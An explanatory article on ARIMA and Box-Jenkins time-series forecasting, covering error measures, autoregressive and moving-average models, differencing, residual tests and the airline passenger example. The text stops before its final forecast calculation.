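# Automatic time-series forecasting, from Box-Jenkins to auto-ARIMA and exponential smoothing: what automation has and has not removed

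## Forecasting a series from its own past: the linear model and its assumptions

A time series is a sequence of measurements of one quantity at regular intervals, such as the monthly sales of a drug, the quarterly output of cement or the daily closing price of a share. Time-series forecasting predicts the next values of the sequence from its past values. Businesses use it to order stock and schedule staff, and governments use it to plan budgets. A pure time-series method can forecast drug sales from past sales alone, without the data on prices, prescriptions and the age of the population that a causal model would need.

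Two families of methods have long dominated practice. ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) models describe how each value of a series correlates with the values before it. Exponential smoothing keeps a running estimate of the level, trend and seasonal pattern and updates it with each new observation. Choosing and fitting an ARIMA model was once skilled manual work. *ARMA Models and the Box–Jenkins Methodology* (Makridakis and Hibon, 1997) reports that an expert spent about an hour on each series in a large forecasting competition published in 1982. Programs now do this automatically, and some neural networks trained on many other series can forecast a new one without being fitted to it. A program that picks an ARIMA model chooses from the same class of equations as the expert did, so the assumptions behind those equations matter as much as before.

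### Horizons, test periods and naive forecasts

The recorded values are $y_1, \dots, y_T$. The forecast horizon $h$ is the number of steps from the last observation to the value being forecast, and $\hat y_{T+h}$ is the forecast of that value. With monthly data, a forecast made in June for December has a horizon of six.

A close fit to the past is weak evidence that a model will forecast well, since a model with enough coefficients can reproduce almost any past. Forecasters therefore hold back the end of the series, fit the model to the rest, and compare its forecasts with the values they held back. In a typical example, OTexts' online textbook chapter *ARIMA models* fits models to Australian sales of corticosteroid drugs from July 1991 to June 2006 and tests them on the following two years. A method can do well or badly on a single test period by chance, so many evaluations move the cut-off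 forward step by step and forecast again from each new one. Hewamalage and colleagues (2023) call the evaluation of forecasts "surprisingly complicated", partly because neighbouring observations depend on one another and the behaviour of a series can change between the fitting period and the test.

The simplest forecast, and the usual benchmark, repeats the last value at every horizon:

$$\hat y_{T+h} = y_T$$

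Forecasters call this the naive forecast. For a series with $m$ seasons in a cycle (12 for monthly data), the seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from the same season one cycle earlier, so next January's forecast is last January's figure. Each of these methods is the best possible forecast for a particular kind of series. *Low-hanging fruit*, a textbook chapter on simple methods, points out that the seasonal naive forecast is optimal when each observation equals the one a cycle earlier plus random noise. Many real series come close enough to this that a more elaborate method is worth using only if it beats the naive forecast on a test period.

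### Measuring the error

Suppose the last five values of a non-seasonal series are 20, 24, 22, 26 and 24, and the next two turn out to be 25 and 20. The naive forecast is 24 for both, so the absolute errors are 1 and 4, and their mean is 2.5. This mean is hard to compare with the error on a series in different units. Three common measures remove the units.

The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each error by the actual value:

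$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{|y_{T+h}-\hat y_{T+h}|}{|y_{T+h}|}$$

Here $H$ is the length of the test period. The two errors are 4% and 20% of the actual values, so the MAPE is 12%.

The symmetric version (sMAPE) divides instead by the average of the actual value and the forecast:

$$\text{sMAPE} = \frac{200}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{|y_{T+h}-\hat y_{T+h}|}{y_{T+h}+\hat y_{T+h}}$$

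The same errors now come to 4.1% and 18.2%, and the sMAPE is 11.1%.

The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) takes its yardstick from the past of the series. It divides the mean absolute error by the mean error that one-step naive forecasts made on the data used for fitting:

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\text{MAE}}{Q}, \qquad Q = \frac{|y_{m+1}-y_1| + |y_{m+2}-y_2| + \cdots + |y_T-y_{T-m}|}{T-m}$$

where MAE is the mean absolute error over the test period, and $m=1$ for a non-seasonal series. In the example the past changes were 4, 2, 4 and 2, with a mean of 3, so the MASE is 2.5/3, or 0.83.

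Hyndman and Koehler (2006) proposed the MASE in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* because percentage measures fail on ordinary data. Their examples include the monthly returns on Walt Disney shares and the sales of a lubricant in large containers. Both series contain exact zeros, where percentage errors are infinite or undefined because they divide by the actual value. The sMAPE can be negative when the values are negative, although later versions avoid this by using absolute values in the denominator. Percentage errors also depend on where the scale's zero is. A forecast of 24 °C on a day that reaches 25 °C is off by 4% in Celsius but 2.3% in Fahrenheit, while the MASE is the same on both scales.

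A MASE above 1 does not show that the naive forecast would have done better over the test period, because the denominator contains only one-step errors while the numerator may contain errors from many steps ahead. For example, on a test of ten quarters of Australian cement production, the better of two fitted models in OTexts has a MASE of 1.27. The denominator is also unreliable for short series. With 24 months of data, it is calculated from only twelve seasonal differences. In *Foundation or Formula?*, which compares Google's pretrained model TimesFM-3 with classical methods, Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026) found that for one simulated seasonal process the denominator varied from series to series by about 33% of its mean with 24 months of data, compared with 9% with 200 months.

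All three measures apply to forecasts of a single number per period. A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the future value with a stated probability, and its coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside. If 80% intervals contain only 65 of 100 outcomes, they are too narrow, and someone who set a safety stock from them would run out more often than planned. Coverage should be considered together with width, because a wide enough interval will always contain the outcome.

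### Autoregression

An autoregressive model predicts a series by regression on its own recent values. The model of order $p$, or AR($p$), is

$$y_t = c + \phi_1 y_{t-1} + \phi_2 y_{t-2} + \cdots + \phi_p y_{t-p} + \varepsilon_t$$

where $c$ is a constant, the $\phi$s are coefficients to estimate, and $\varepsilon_t$ is white noise: a sequence of errors with mean zero, constant variance and no correlation with one another.

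Take the AR(1) model with a mean of 100 and a coefficient of 0.7. The constant is then $100 \times (1-0.7) = 30$, and the equation is $y_t = 30 + 0.7\,y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$. It says the same thing as

$$y_t - 100 = 0.7\,(y_{t-1}-100) + \varepsilon_t$$

so on average 70% of any distance from the mean survives to the next period. Let the last observation be 110. The future error is unknown and its best guess is zero, which makes the first forecast $30 + 0.7 \times 110 = 107$. The second step has no observation to start from, so the forecast takes its place: $30 + 0.7 \times 107 = 104.9$. The third is $30 + 0.7 \times 104.9 = 103.4$, and the forecasts go on closing in on 100.

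The intervals come from the same equation. Substituting it into itself again and again turns the AR(1) model into a sum of past errors with shrinking weights:

$$y_t = 100 + \varepsilon_t + 0.7\,\varepsilon_{t-1} + 0.49\,\varepsilon_{t-2} + 0.343\,\varepsilon_{t-3} + \cdots$$

The error in a one-step forecast is $\varepsilon_{T+1}$. The error in a two-step forecast is $\varepsilon_{T+2} + 0.7\,\varepsilon_{T+1}$, which has $1 + 0.49 = 1.49$ times the variance of a single $\varepsilon$. Suppose each $\varepsilon$ is normal with a standard deviation of 2, as in Ebrahim and El-Kotory's simulation of this process. A 95% interval then extends 1.96 standard deviations of the forecast error on either side of the forecast.

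| Steps ahead | Forecast | Standard deviation of the forecast error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 107.0 | 2.00 | 103.1 to 110.9 |
| 2 | 104.9 | 2.44 | 100.1 to 109.7 |
| 3 | 103.4 | 2.63 | 98.3 to 108.6 |
| 12 | 100.1 | 2.80 | 94.6 to 105.6 |

After a year, the last observation has almost no influence and the interval barely widens further. The AR(1) forecast's advantage over the naive forecast, which stays at 110, grows with the horizon. Averaged over many starting points, the naive forecast has a mean squared error of 4.7 at one step, against 4.0 for the AR(1) forecast. At long horizons, the figures are 15.7 and 7.8.

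The coefficient determines how an AR(1) series behaves. At zero the series is white noise around its mean, and a negative coefficient makes it jump from one side of the mean to the other. The pull towards the mean weakens as the coefficient approaches 1 and vanishes at 1, so analysts restrict the coefficient to between −1 and 1. Higher-order models have similar but more complicated restrictions.

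### Moving-average terms

A shock sometimes affects a series for a fixed number of periods and then stops. A late delivery, for example, lowers this month's sales and raises next month's. The moving-average model of order $q$, or MA($q$), handles such cases with past forecast errors as predictors:

$$y_t = c + \varepsilon_t + \sum_{j=1}^{q}\theta_j\,\varepsilon_{t-j}$$

A moving-average model has little to do with the moving averages that people use to smooth a chart. In the model $y_t = 20 + \varepsilon_t + 0.8\,\varepsilon_{t-1}$, an error of +2 in the last period gives a forecast of 21.6 for the next period and 20 for every period after that.

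Nobody can observe the errors directly, so software estimates them one at a time by subtracting the model's one-step forecast from each observation, starting from a guess for the first error. With a coefficient of 0.8, a mistake in that guess shrinks by a fifth at each step and soon becomes negligible. With a coefficient of 1.25, the mistake would grow, and older observations would affect the forecast more than recent ones. Statisticians therefore require the coefficient of an MA(1) model to lie between −1 and 1 as well, a condition they call invertibility.

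The two kinds of term combine by addition into an ARMA($p,q$) model. OTexts fits one to Egypt's exports as a percentage of GDP between 1960 and 2017:

$$z_t = 1.68\,z_{t-1} - 0.80\,z_{t-2} + \varepsilon_t - 0.69\,\varepsilon_{t-1}$$

where $z_t$ is the distance of exports from their mean of about 20% of GDP. The two autoregressive coefficients together produce cycles, here with an average length of about 18 years, and the forecasts swing up and down around the mean with decreasing amplitude. An AR(1) model could not do this.

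### Differencing

The equations so far describe a series that keeps returning to a fixed mean. They suit stationary series, whose mean, variance and autocorrelations (correlations between the series and its own earlier values) do not change over time. Duke University's *Stationarity and differencing* explains that stationarity is useful in practice because the forecaster can simply predict that the statistical properties of the past will continue. A series with a trend or a seasonal pattern is not stationary, because its mean depends on the date. A series with irregular cycles can be. The Canadian lynx population repeatedly rose and then crashed as the animals outgrew their food supply, but the crashes did not come at fixed intervals, and OTexts classes the annual count of lynx furs as stationary.

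Differencing turns many non-stationary series into stationary ones by replacing each value with its change:

$$y'_t = y_t - y_{t-1}$$

Google's share price had no fixed mean in 2015, but its daily changes looked like white noise. A series whose changes are white noise is a random walk, $y_t = y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$. The best forecast of a random walk at every horizon is its last value, which is the naive forecast. If the changes also lack a fixed mean, the analyst can difference a second time and model the change in the changes. Real data almost never need a third differencing.

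An ARIMA($p,d,q$) model is an ARMA model for a series differenced $d$ times:

$$y'_t = c + \sum_{i=1}^{p}\phi_i\,y'_{t-i} + \varepsilon_t + \sum_{j=1}^{q}\theta_j\,\varepsilon_{t-j}$$

where $y'_t$ now stands for the series after all $d$ differences. The forecasts of the changes then have to go back into forecasts of the level by addition, which is the "integrated" part of the name. Suppose that a series stands at 100 after rising by 4, and that its changes follow an AR(1) model with coefficient 0.5 and no constant. The forecast changes are 2, 1, 0.5 and so on, and the forecast level climbs through 102, 103 and 103.5 towards 104, where it stays. Nothing pulls it back to an old mean.

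At long horizons, the order of differencing $d$ and the constant $c$ matter more than all the other terms. With $d=0$ and a constant, the forecasts settle at the mean and the prediction intervals stop widening. With $d=1$, the forecasts level off without a constant and follow a straight line with one, while the intervals widen without limit. With $d=2$, the forecasts follow a straight line even without a constant. Adding one would make them quadratic, which the software used in the OTexts chapter does not allow.

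Differencing a series too many times also introduces correlation that was not there before. White-noise errors are uncorrelated, but each difference between successive errors, $\varepsilon_t - \varepsilon_{t-1}$, has a correlation of −0.5 with the difference before it. The model then needs an extra coefficient to account for this correlation.

### Seasonal terms

For seasonal data, the same operations apply at a lag of one cycle, or $m$ periods. A seasonal difference is $y_t - y_{t-m}$, for example this January minus last January. If these differences are white noise, the best forecast is the seasonal naive one. Seasonal autoregressive and moving-average terms use values and errors from $m$, $2m$ or more periods earlier. The seasonal orders go in a second bracket, as in ARIMA$(p,d,q)(P,D,Q)_m$.

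The compact way to write the model uses the backshift symbol $B$, which moves a series back one step, so that $By_t = y_{t-1}$ and $B^{12}y_t = y_{t-12}$. A first difference is then $(1-B)y_t$ and a seasonal one is $(1-B^m)y_t$. For quarterly data, let $u_t = (1-B)(1-B^4)\,y_t$ be the series after one difference of each kind. The ARIMA$(1,1,1)(1,1,1)_4$ model is then

$$(1-\phi B)(1-\Phi B^4)\,u_t = (1+\theta B)(1+\Theta B^4)\,\varepsilon_t$$

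with capital letters for the seasonal coefficients. Higher orders add further powers of $B$ inside the brackets.

The brackets multiply, and this has a consequence that the notation hides. One of the processes that Ebrahim and El-Kotory simulate is ARIMA$(1,0,0)(1,1,0)_{12}$ with coefficients 0.6 and 0.5. If $w_t$ denotes the change from the same month a year earlier, multiplying out gives

$$w_t = 0.6\,w_{t-1} + 0.5\,w_{t-12} - 0.3\,w_{t-13} + \varepsilon_t$$

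The two coefficients produce three terms, and the last, with coefficient $-0.6 \times 0.5$, prevents double counting. Suppose last month was 10 above its value a year earlier, and the annual changes twelve and thirteen months ago were 4 and 6. The forecast change is then $6 + 2 - 1.8 = 6.2$, so the forecast is last year's figure for the month plus 6.2.

### The assumptions and what happens when they fail

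The forecasts and intervals above are correct if the equation generated the data. Applying them to sales or exports requires six assumptions, and violating some of them does much more harm than violating others.

In practice, the most important assumption is that the coefficients are constant, meaning that the relation between neighbouring values stays the same throughout the fitting period and into the future. If the relation changes halfway through the record, the estimate is a compromise between two regimes and may suit neither. A sudden jump in the level is especially awkward because the values before it sit on one side of the overall mean and the values after it on the other, which looks like strong persistence and pushes an AR(1) coefficient towards 1. No method can predict a future jump from the series alone. Makridakis and Hibon single out business and economic data as a domain where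 nobody can count on constant patterns, and they connect this with the disappointing record of hand-built ARIMA models there.

If the analyst differences a series too little to make it stationary, the forecasts return to a mean that the series no longer follows, and their intervals are too narrow. Differencing too much adds false correlations and makes the intervals widen without limit. A series that fluctuates around a fixed straight line returns to that line after a shock, and a forecast from differenced data ignores this. Makridakis and Hibon compared differencing with fitting a straight line on 1,001 series. Differencing was slightly better at short horizons and the fitted line was slightly better at long ones, but most of the differences in accuracy were too small to be statistically significant.

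When the error variance is not constant, point forecasts suffer little and intervals suffer a lot. In many sales series the fluctuations grow with the level, and taking logarithms usually cures that. Financial series have quiet and turbulent spells instead. The standard description is a GARCH model, in which a large error raises the variance of the next one. Ebrahim and El-Kotory simulate a case with the rule

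$$\sigma_t^2 = 0.1 + 0.1\,\varepsilon_{t-1}^2 + 0.85\,\sigma_{t-1}^2$$

whose long-run variance is 2. After an error of 5 in an average period, the next variance is $0.1 + 2.5 + 1.7 = 4.3$. An interval built on the long-run figure would then cover about 82% of outcomes, not 95%. In a calm spell it would be wider than necessary.

Normal errors are needed only for the intervals, where they supply the 1.96. The normal formula can work badly for slow-moving spare parts. In another of the simulated processes, an item has a 30% chance of any demand in a period and an average order of five when demand occurs. The mean demand is 1.5 per period and the standard deviation about 2.5, so the formula gives a 95% interval from roughly −3.5 to 6.5 units. Demand cannot be negative, so more than half of the range below the mean is impossible. If the errors are uncorrelated but not normal, a common remedy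 is the bootstrap, in which the software draws at random from the model's past errors to simulate many futures and takes the interval from the results.

Even when the errors meet the model's assumptions, the usual prediction intervals tend to be too narrow. OTexts explains that the formula accounts for variation in future errors but not for uncertainty about the coefficients and the orders. In the AR(1) example, if the true coefficient were 0.8 and the estimate 0.7, the true long-run standard deviation would be 3.3, but the model would give 2.8. Every long-range interval would then be about 16% too narrow.

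The series also has to contain everything relevant to its own future, or at least everything the forecaster will use. Last year's sales do not reflect a planned price cut, a new competitor or a change in the law. An OTexts example fits a seasonal ARIMA model to employment in US leisure and hospitality up to September 2019. The model passes its checks, and its three-year forecast extends the upward trend. In April 2020, with restaurants and hotels closed by the pandemic, the sector lost nearly half of its jobs. An analyst could not have predicted this in September 2019 either, but by March 2020 anyone following the news had relevant information that was not in the series. Analysts can add outside variables to an ARIMA model, but they then have to choose those variables and often forecast them too.

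### Linearity and Wold's theorem

Linearity looks like the most drastic assumption. It means that a value 20 above the mean has exactly twice the effect of a value 10 above it, and a value 10 below has an equal and opposite effect to one 10 above. Few real mechanisms work this way. For example, a new product's growth slows as its market fills up, so a model that has fitted a straight drift to the steep part of the curve will overshoot once the curve flattens.

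A theorem by the Swedish statistician Herman Wold explains why linear models nevertheless work on so many series. Wold proved in 1938 that any stationary series with mean zero can be written as

$$y_t = \sum_{j=0}^{\infty} \psi_j\,\varepsilon_{t-j} + \eta_t, \qquad \psi_0 = 1, \quad \sum_{j=0}^{\infty}\psi_j^2 < \infty$$

Here $\eta_t$ is a part that a linear formula can predict perfectly from the distant past, such as an exact sine wave, and the $\varepsilon$s are the errors of the best linear one-step forecast. The AR(1) model written as a sum of past errors, with weights 1, 0.7, 0.49 and so on, is a special case. The theorem covers even stationary series whose true mechanism is not linear. However, it requires infinitely many weights, which no finite record could determine. ARMA models address this by using a handful of coefficients to generate an infinite sequence of weights that can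 approximate a great variety of patterns. The theorem does not help in choosing $p$ and $q$.

Nor does it make the best linear forecast the best forecast. The errors in Wold's formula are uncorrelated, which is weaker than independent. Zero correlation rules out any linear relation between one error and the next but leaves room for other relations. An extreme case is the rule

$$x_{t+1} = 4x_t(1-x_t)$$

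Starting from 0.3, the rule produces 0.84, then 0.538, then 0.994. For nearly every starting value between 0 and 1, the sequence has a long-run mean of 0.5, a variance of 1/8 and no autocorrelation at any lag. An ARIMA program would therefore treat it as white noise, and the best linear forecast is always 0.5, although anyone who knows the rule can compute the next value exactly. The best linear forecast is also the best possible forecast when the errors in Wold's representation are independent, as they are when the whole series follows a normal distribution. Most series lie between these two cases, and how much a non-linear method improves their forecasts has to be measured on test periods.

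### From Yule to Box and Jenkins

The autoregressive equation goes back to the British statistician Udny Yule in the 1920s. Yule (1927) used dice throws to add random errors to a smooth periodic curve and observed that, given enough cycles, the standard methods of the day would still recover the period. Sunspot numbers did not fit this pattern, and Yule modelled them with an equation in which random disturbances alter the later course of the series. In the same year the Russian economist Eugen Slutzky showed that sums of random numbers can rise and fall in waves much like business cycles. His result reached a wider audience when Slutzky (1937) appeared in English as *The Summation of Random Causes as the Source of Cyclic Processes*. Wold combined the autoregressive and moving-average schemes in 1938 but, according to Stockholm University's *A brief history of time series analysis*, could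 not derive the likelihood function needed to estimate the combined model. The calculations were in any case too heavy until affordable computers arrived in the mid-1960s. In 1970 George Box and Gwilym Jenkins published the book that turned the theory into a working procedure, with rules for making a series stationary, plots for choosing the orders, computer programs for the estimation, and a final check on the errors.

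## Building an ARIMA model by hand

Box and Jenkins's *Time Series Analysis: Forecasting and Control* (1970) gave analysts a three-stage cycle. *Stochastic Model Building*, O'Reilly's extract from the fourth edition, defines the stages. In identification, the analyst uses the data, and any knowledge of how they arose, to choose a few simple models "worthy to be entertained". In estimation, the analyst finds the coefficients of one of these models. In diagnostic checking, the analyst looks for signs that the fitted model is inadequate and uses them to improve it. The cycle repeats until the checks reveal nothing more to correct. The economist Denise Osborn thinks the book was influential more because it explained these ideas well than because they were new.

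The book's monthly counts of international airline passengers from January 1949 to December 1960, in thousands, have become the standard example. SAS's *Seasonal Model for the Airline Series*, a worked example in a software manual, lists all 144 values.

### Plotting and transforming the series

The analyst starts with a graph. Airline traffic grew from 112 thousand passengers in the first month to 432 thousand in the last, with a peak every July or August and a dip every November. The seasonal gap between the busiest and quietest months also grew, from 44 thousand passengers in 1949 to 232 thousand in 1960.

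An ARIMA model assumes errors of constant size, so most analysts would take logarithms here, which turn equal percentage changes into equal distances. The busiest month had 1.42 times as many passengers as the quietest in 1949 and 1.59 times as many in 1960. Logarithms therefore remove most of the growth in the swing but not all of it, and another analyst could argue for a stronger transformation from the same family:

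$$x^{(\lambda)} = \frac{x^\lambda - 1}{\lambda}$$

This becomes the logarithm as $\lambda$ approaches zero, and negative values of $\lambda$ compress large numbers more than the logarithm does.

The choice of transformation affects every later step, because it changes the correlations the analyst uses to choose the model's orders. Hopwood, McKeown and Newbold (1982), in *Time Series Forecasting Models Involving Power Transformations*, give the example of 96 quarters of earnings per share at Freeport Minerals. After a power transformation and differencing, neighbouring values were correlated, and the model needed a moving-average term at lag 1. Without the power transformation, that correlation was very small, and an analyst would probably have left the term out.

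Experts disagreed publicly about transforming the data. In 1973 the statisticians Chatfield and Prothero took logarithms of a company's monthly sales, followed the Box-Jenkins method and found the forecasts unsatisfactory. Several commentators blamed the logarithms. Later evidence on whether power transformations improve forecasts is mixed. Hopwood and colleagues reported that a study of 21 economic series had found the transformations not worth the trouble, but that their own study of 50 earnings series found a noticeable gain.

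Some corrections have to come before any transformation. A monthly total depends on the number of working days in the month, and a strike can distort it. Anderson (1977) accepts such adjustments in *The Box-Jenkins approach to time series analysis*, a tutorial from Britain's Civil Service College, but finds it hard to know where to stop, for example whether an analyst who corrects for strikes should also correct for a work-to-rule.

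### Choosing the differences

To decide whether the series needs differencing, the analyst calculates its autocorrelations. The sample autocorrelation at lag $k$ is

$$r_k = \frac{\sum_{t=k+1}^{n}(y_t-\bar y)(y_{t-k}-\bar y)}{\sum_{t=1}^{n}(y_t-\bar y)^2}$$

where $n$ is the length of the series and $\bar y$ its mean. In a stationary series these values usually fall towards zero within a few lags. In a series that needs differencing they decline slowly. Miller and Hickman (1973), in *Time Series Analysis and Forecasting*, showed actuaries how to use this on a quarterly index of car insurance claim costs from 1954 to 1970:

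| Series | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Lag 3 | Lag 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| First difference | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Second difference | −0.54 | 0.15 | 0.02 | −0.05 |

They differenced twice because only the correlations in the last row die out quickly. The second difference may not have been needed, since −0.54 is close to the −0.5 that an unnecessary difference creates, and a bend in the trend might explain the high correlations in the middle row. Anderson also uses the variance as a guide. The daily changes in the share price of the chemical company I.C.I. looked stationary, and differencing them again visibly increased their spread, so one difference was enough.

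The logged airline series has both a trend and a seasonal pattern, and the classic treatment takes one ordinary and one seasonal difference:

$$w_t = (1-B)(1-B^{12})\log y_t$$

Each $w_t$ is one month's growth minus the growth in the same month a year earlier. The first value is for February 1950. The logarithm rose by 0.091 from January to February that year and by 0.052 between the same months of 1949, so $w_t$ is 0.039. Differencing uses up 13 observations and leaves 131. Their mean is 0.0003, which is practically zero compared with their standard deviation of 0.046, so the model needs no constant.

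An analyst who believes the seasonal pattern is fixed could reasonably take only the ordinary difference instead, and estimate a separate average change for each month. The seasonal difference lets the pattern drift over the years but shortens the series by a year.

### Reading the orders from the correlations

The analyst next chooses $p$ and $q$ for the differenced series by comparing plots of its autocorrelations and partial autocorrelations. The partial autocorrelation at lag $k$ is the correlation between values $k$ steps apart after removing the effect of the values between them. It equals the last coefficient in an autoregression of order $k$. In an AR(1) process with coefficient 0.7, values two steps apart have a correlation of 0.49, but all of it comes through the value in the middle, so the partial autocorrelation at lag 2 is zero.

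| Autocorrelations | Partial autocorrelations | Suggested model |
|---|---|---|
| Die away gradually | Cut off after lag $p$ | AR($p$) |
| Cut off after lag $q$ | Die away gradually | MA($q$) |
| Die away gradually | Die away gradually | Mixed ARMA |
| All close to zero | All close to zero | White noise |
| Decline slowly, almost in a straight line | Very large at lag 1 | Difference the series first |

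A sample value is almost never exactly zero, so "cut off" means all later values lie inside a band. For partial autocorrelations the band is about $\pm 2/\sqrt{n}$. For autocorrelations beyond lag $q$ it is wider, because the variance of $r_k$ is then roughly $(1 + 2r_1^2 + \cdots + 2r_q^2)/n$. About one value in twenty will fall outside the band by chance. Anderson warns that these values tend to come in groups, because neighbouring estimates depend on one another.

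Anderson tested this method on four simulated series of 200 values, which is longer than most real series. The partial autocorrelations of one series were 0.43, 0.36, −0.16 and 0.11, with a band of ±0.14. The first three fall outside the band, so by the table this is an AR(3) process, but Anderson had generated it with an AR(2) model. Fitting an AR(3) model did not reveal the mistake, because the unnecessary third coefficient was −0.17 with a standard error of 0.07, which is statistically significant.

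Mixed models are harder still, because "dies away" gives no number to read off. Consider the ARMA(1,1) process

$$y_t = 0.5\,y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t + 0.5\,\varepsilon_{t-1}$$

The process's true autocorrelations at lags 1 to 4 are 0.71, 0.36, 0.18 and 0.09, and its true partial autocorrelations are 0.71, −0.31, 0.15 and −0.08. Suppose that a sample of 80 values reproduced them exactly. The band for the partial autocorrelations is ±0.22, so they seem to cut off after lag 2, which suggests an AR(2) model. The band for the autocorrelations is about ±0.32 at lag 2 and ±0.34 at lag 3, so they also seem to cut off after lag 2, which suggests an MA(2) model. Neither plot points to the correct model, and a real sample would add noise. When Anderson simulated 80 values from this process, the plots differed considerably from the theoretical ones.

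Two mixed models can also be the same model in disguise. NCSS's *The Box Jenkins Method* gives the example

$$(1-0.5B)(1-0.3B)\,y_t = (1-0.3B)\,\varepsilon_t$$

which looks like an ARMA(2,1). The bracket $(1-0.3B)$ appears on both sides and cancels, and an AR(1) with coefficient 0.5 remains. When the brackets nearly cancel, many pairs of coefficients fit almost equally well and the estimates become unstable. For this reason Anderson tells analysts never to raise $p$ and $q$ at the same time.

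### The airline correlations

These are the main correlations of the differenced airline series, as SAS calculates them. The last column gives the theoretical autocorrelations of the model that analysts settle on.

| Lag | Autocorrelation | Band | Partial autocorrelation | Autocorrelation in the final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.34 | ±0.17 | −0.34 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 0.11 | ±0.19 | −0.01 | 0 |
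| 3 | −0.20 | ±0.20 | −0.19 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.18 | ±0.20 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 11 | 0.06 | ±0.21 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 12 | −0.39 | ±0.21 | −0.34 | −0.43 |
| 13 | 0.15 | ±0.23 | −0.11 | 0.15 |

The autocorrelations at lags 1 and 12 stand out, which usually suggests one ordinary and one seasonal moving-average term. The full model is then ARIMA$(0,1,1)(0,1,1)_{12}$. Multiplying the two terms also produces small positive autocorrelations at lags 11 and 13, and the sample roughly matches this pattern.

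An analyst could also reasonably try ARIMA$(1,1,0)(0,1,1)_{12}$ from the same plots. An AR(1) term with coefficient −0.34 would give an autocorrelation of 0.12 and a partial autocorrelation of zero at lag 2, which are closer to the observed 0.11 and −0.01 than the moving-average model's values. The correlation at lag 3 lies just outside its band, and choosing the classic model means treating that as chance.

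The seasonal orders rest on even less evidence, since twelve years of data give only about eleven annual changes for each month. Makridakis and Hibon say there is practically never enough data to settle the seasonal part with confidence, so users proceed by trial and error. Anderson calls the task "extremely difficult" for a non-expert, and even a skilled analyst usually repeats the cycle several times.

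### Estimating the coefficients

Once the analyst has proposed the orders, a program does the rest of the fitting. It tries a pair of coefficients, works through the series to calculate the one-step errors, and adjusts the pair until the sum of squared errors, or a closely related likelihood, stops improving. For the airline data, the maximum-likelihood estimates in a later edition of SAS's *Seasonal Model for the Airline Series* give

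$$w_t = (1 - 0.402B)(1 - 0.557B^{12})\,\varepsilon_t$$

with standard errors of 0.080 and 0.084. The estimated standard deviation of $\varepsilon_t$ is 0.037, or about 3.7% of the passenger total. Some programs define moving-average coefficients with a plus sign in the brackets and would print both as negative.

Estimation needs the least judgement of any step. The analyst may supply starting values, and in the 1970s careful analysts also plotted the sum of squares for different coefficients to make sure the program had not stopped at a local minimum. Different fitting methods give slightly different estimates. The older SAS example uses least squares and obtains 0.396 and 0.613, while MathWorks' *Estimate Multiplicative ARIMA Model* reports 0.377 and 0.572. All four values lie within one standard error of the estimates above.

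### Testing the residuals

If the model has captured all the linear dependence in the series, its one-step errors on the fitted data, the residuals, should look like white noise. Analysts plot their autocorrelations and also test them as a group. The standard group test comes from Ljung and Box (1977), in *On a Measure of Lack of Fit in Time Series Models*:

$$Q = n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{h}\frac{r_k^2}{n-k}$$

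Here $n$ is the number of residuals, $r_k$ their autocorrelation at lag $k$, and $h$ the number of lags in the test. If the model is correct, $Q$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom are $h$ minus the number of estimated ARMA coefficients. A large $Q$ means the residuals are still correlated.

In the older SAS example, the first six residual autocorrelations of the airline model are 0.022, 0.024, −0.125, −0.129, 0.057 and 0.065. The formula gives a $Q$ of 5.6 with four degrees of freedom. The model passes because this is below 9.5, the threshold for rejection at the 5% level. Over 24 lags, $Q$ is 25.0 with 22 degrees of freedom, and a correct model would produce a larger value about 30% of the time. Nearly a third of this $Q$ comes from a single autocorrelation of 0.22 at lag 23, which is outside the usual band. The analyst has to decide whether a 23-month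 lag could be meaningful for air travel. Most would leave the model unchanged, since chance alone should put about one of 24 values outside the band.

The older Box-Pierce test used the simpler sum $n\sum r_k^2$. Ljung and Box found by simulation that its values were too low. With 100 observations and 20 lags, the old test rejected a correct model in 2.5% of trials and the new test in 5.8%, when the intended rate was 5%.

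However, the test often fails to detect that a model lacks a term. Ljung and Box fitted AR(1) models to series of 100 values from AR(2) processes. When the omitted factor was moderate ($1-0.3B$), the test detected the problem in 29% of trials with 10 lags and 24% with 30 lags. Fitting the larger model and testing the extra coefficient detected it in 60%. Including more lags makes the test less sensitive to autocorrelation at the first few, while including too few can miss leftover seasonality. Hyndman (2014), in *Thoughts on the Ljung-Box test*, recalls recommending 10 lags for non-seasonal data and two full seasonal cycles for seasonal data. Hyndman adds that even a useful model will fail the test on a long series, because the test then detects correlations too small to matter.

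Some faults do not increase $Q$. Superfluous coefficients make the residuals look less correlated. A variance that changes over time need not create correlation between the residuals, and MathWorks' *Ljung-Box Q-Test* recommends running the test on the squared residuals to detect it. The test can also miss non-linear dependence, such as that in the sequence generated by $x_{t+1} = 4x_t(1-x_t)$. Since the test uses only past errors, it cannot show that the series is about to change.

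### Revising the model

When a check fails, the pattern in the residuals suggests what to try next. If correlation remains at lag 12, for example, the analyst adds another seasonal term. When the model passes the checks, the analyst may still add one coefficient to see whether it is significant. Box and Jenkins called this procedure overfitting, though the word now usually means fitting noise. The procedure led Anderson to keep the false third coefficient in the model of the simulated AR(2) series.

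Makridakis and Hibon observe that analysts following this cycle could nearly always find a model with random residuals, and often more than one. The software company Estima gives an example using the gap between ten-year and three-month US interest rates from 1960 to 2008. The decision on differencing "could go either way", and Estima leaves the series undifferenced. AR(2) and ARMA(1,1) models fail the residual checks. An AR(7) model looks adequate, and so does a mixed model with autoregressive terms at lags 1 and 2 and moving-average terms at lags 1 and 7. Two common selection criteria rank these two models differently. On the last 50 quarters, the mixed model's forecasts were slightly more accurate.

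Estima concludes that two people may build very different models from the same data, but that models with a nearly identical fit usually give nearly identical forecasts. The forecasts are most likely to agree at short horizons. If only one of two analysts had differenced the interest-rate gap, their long-range forecasts could have diverged even if their models fit the past similarly well.

### Calculating a forecast

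To forecast the airline series for January 1961, the analyst multiplies out the brackets, moves everything known to the right-hand side and sets the future error to zero:

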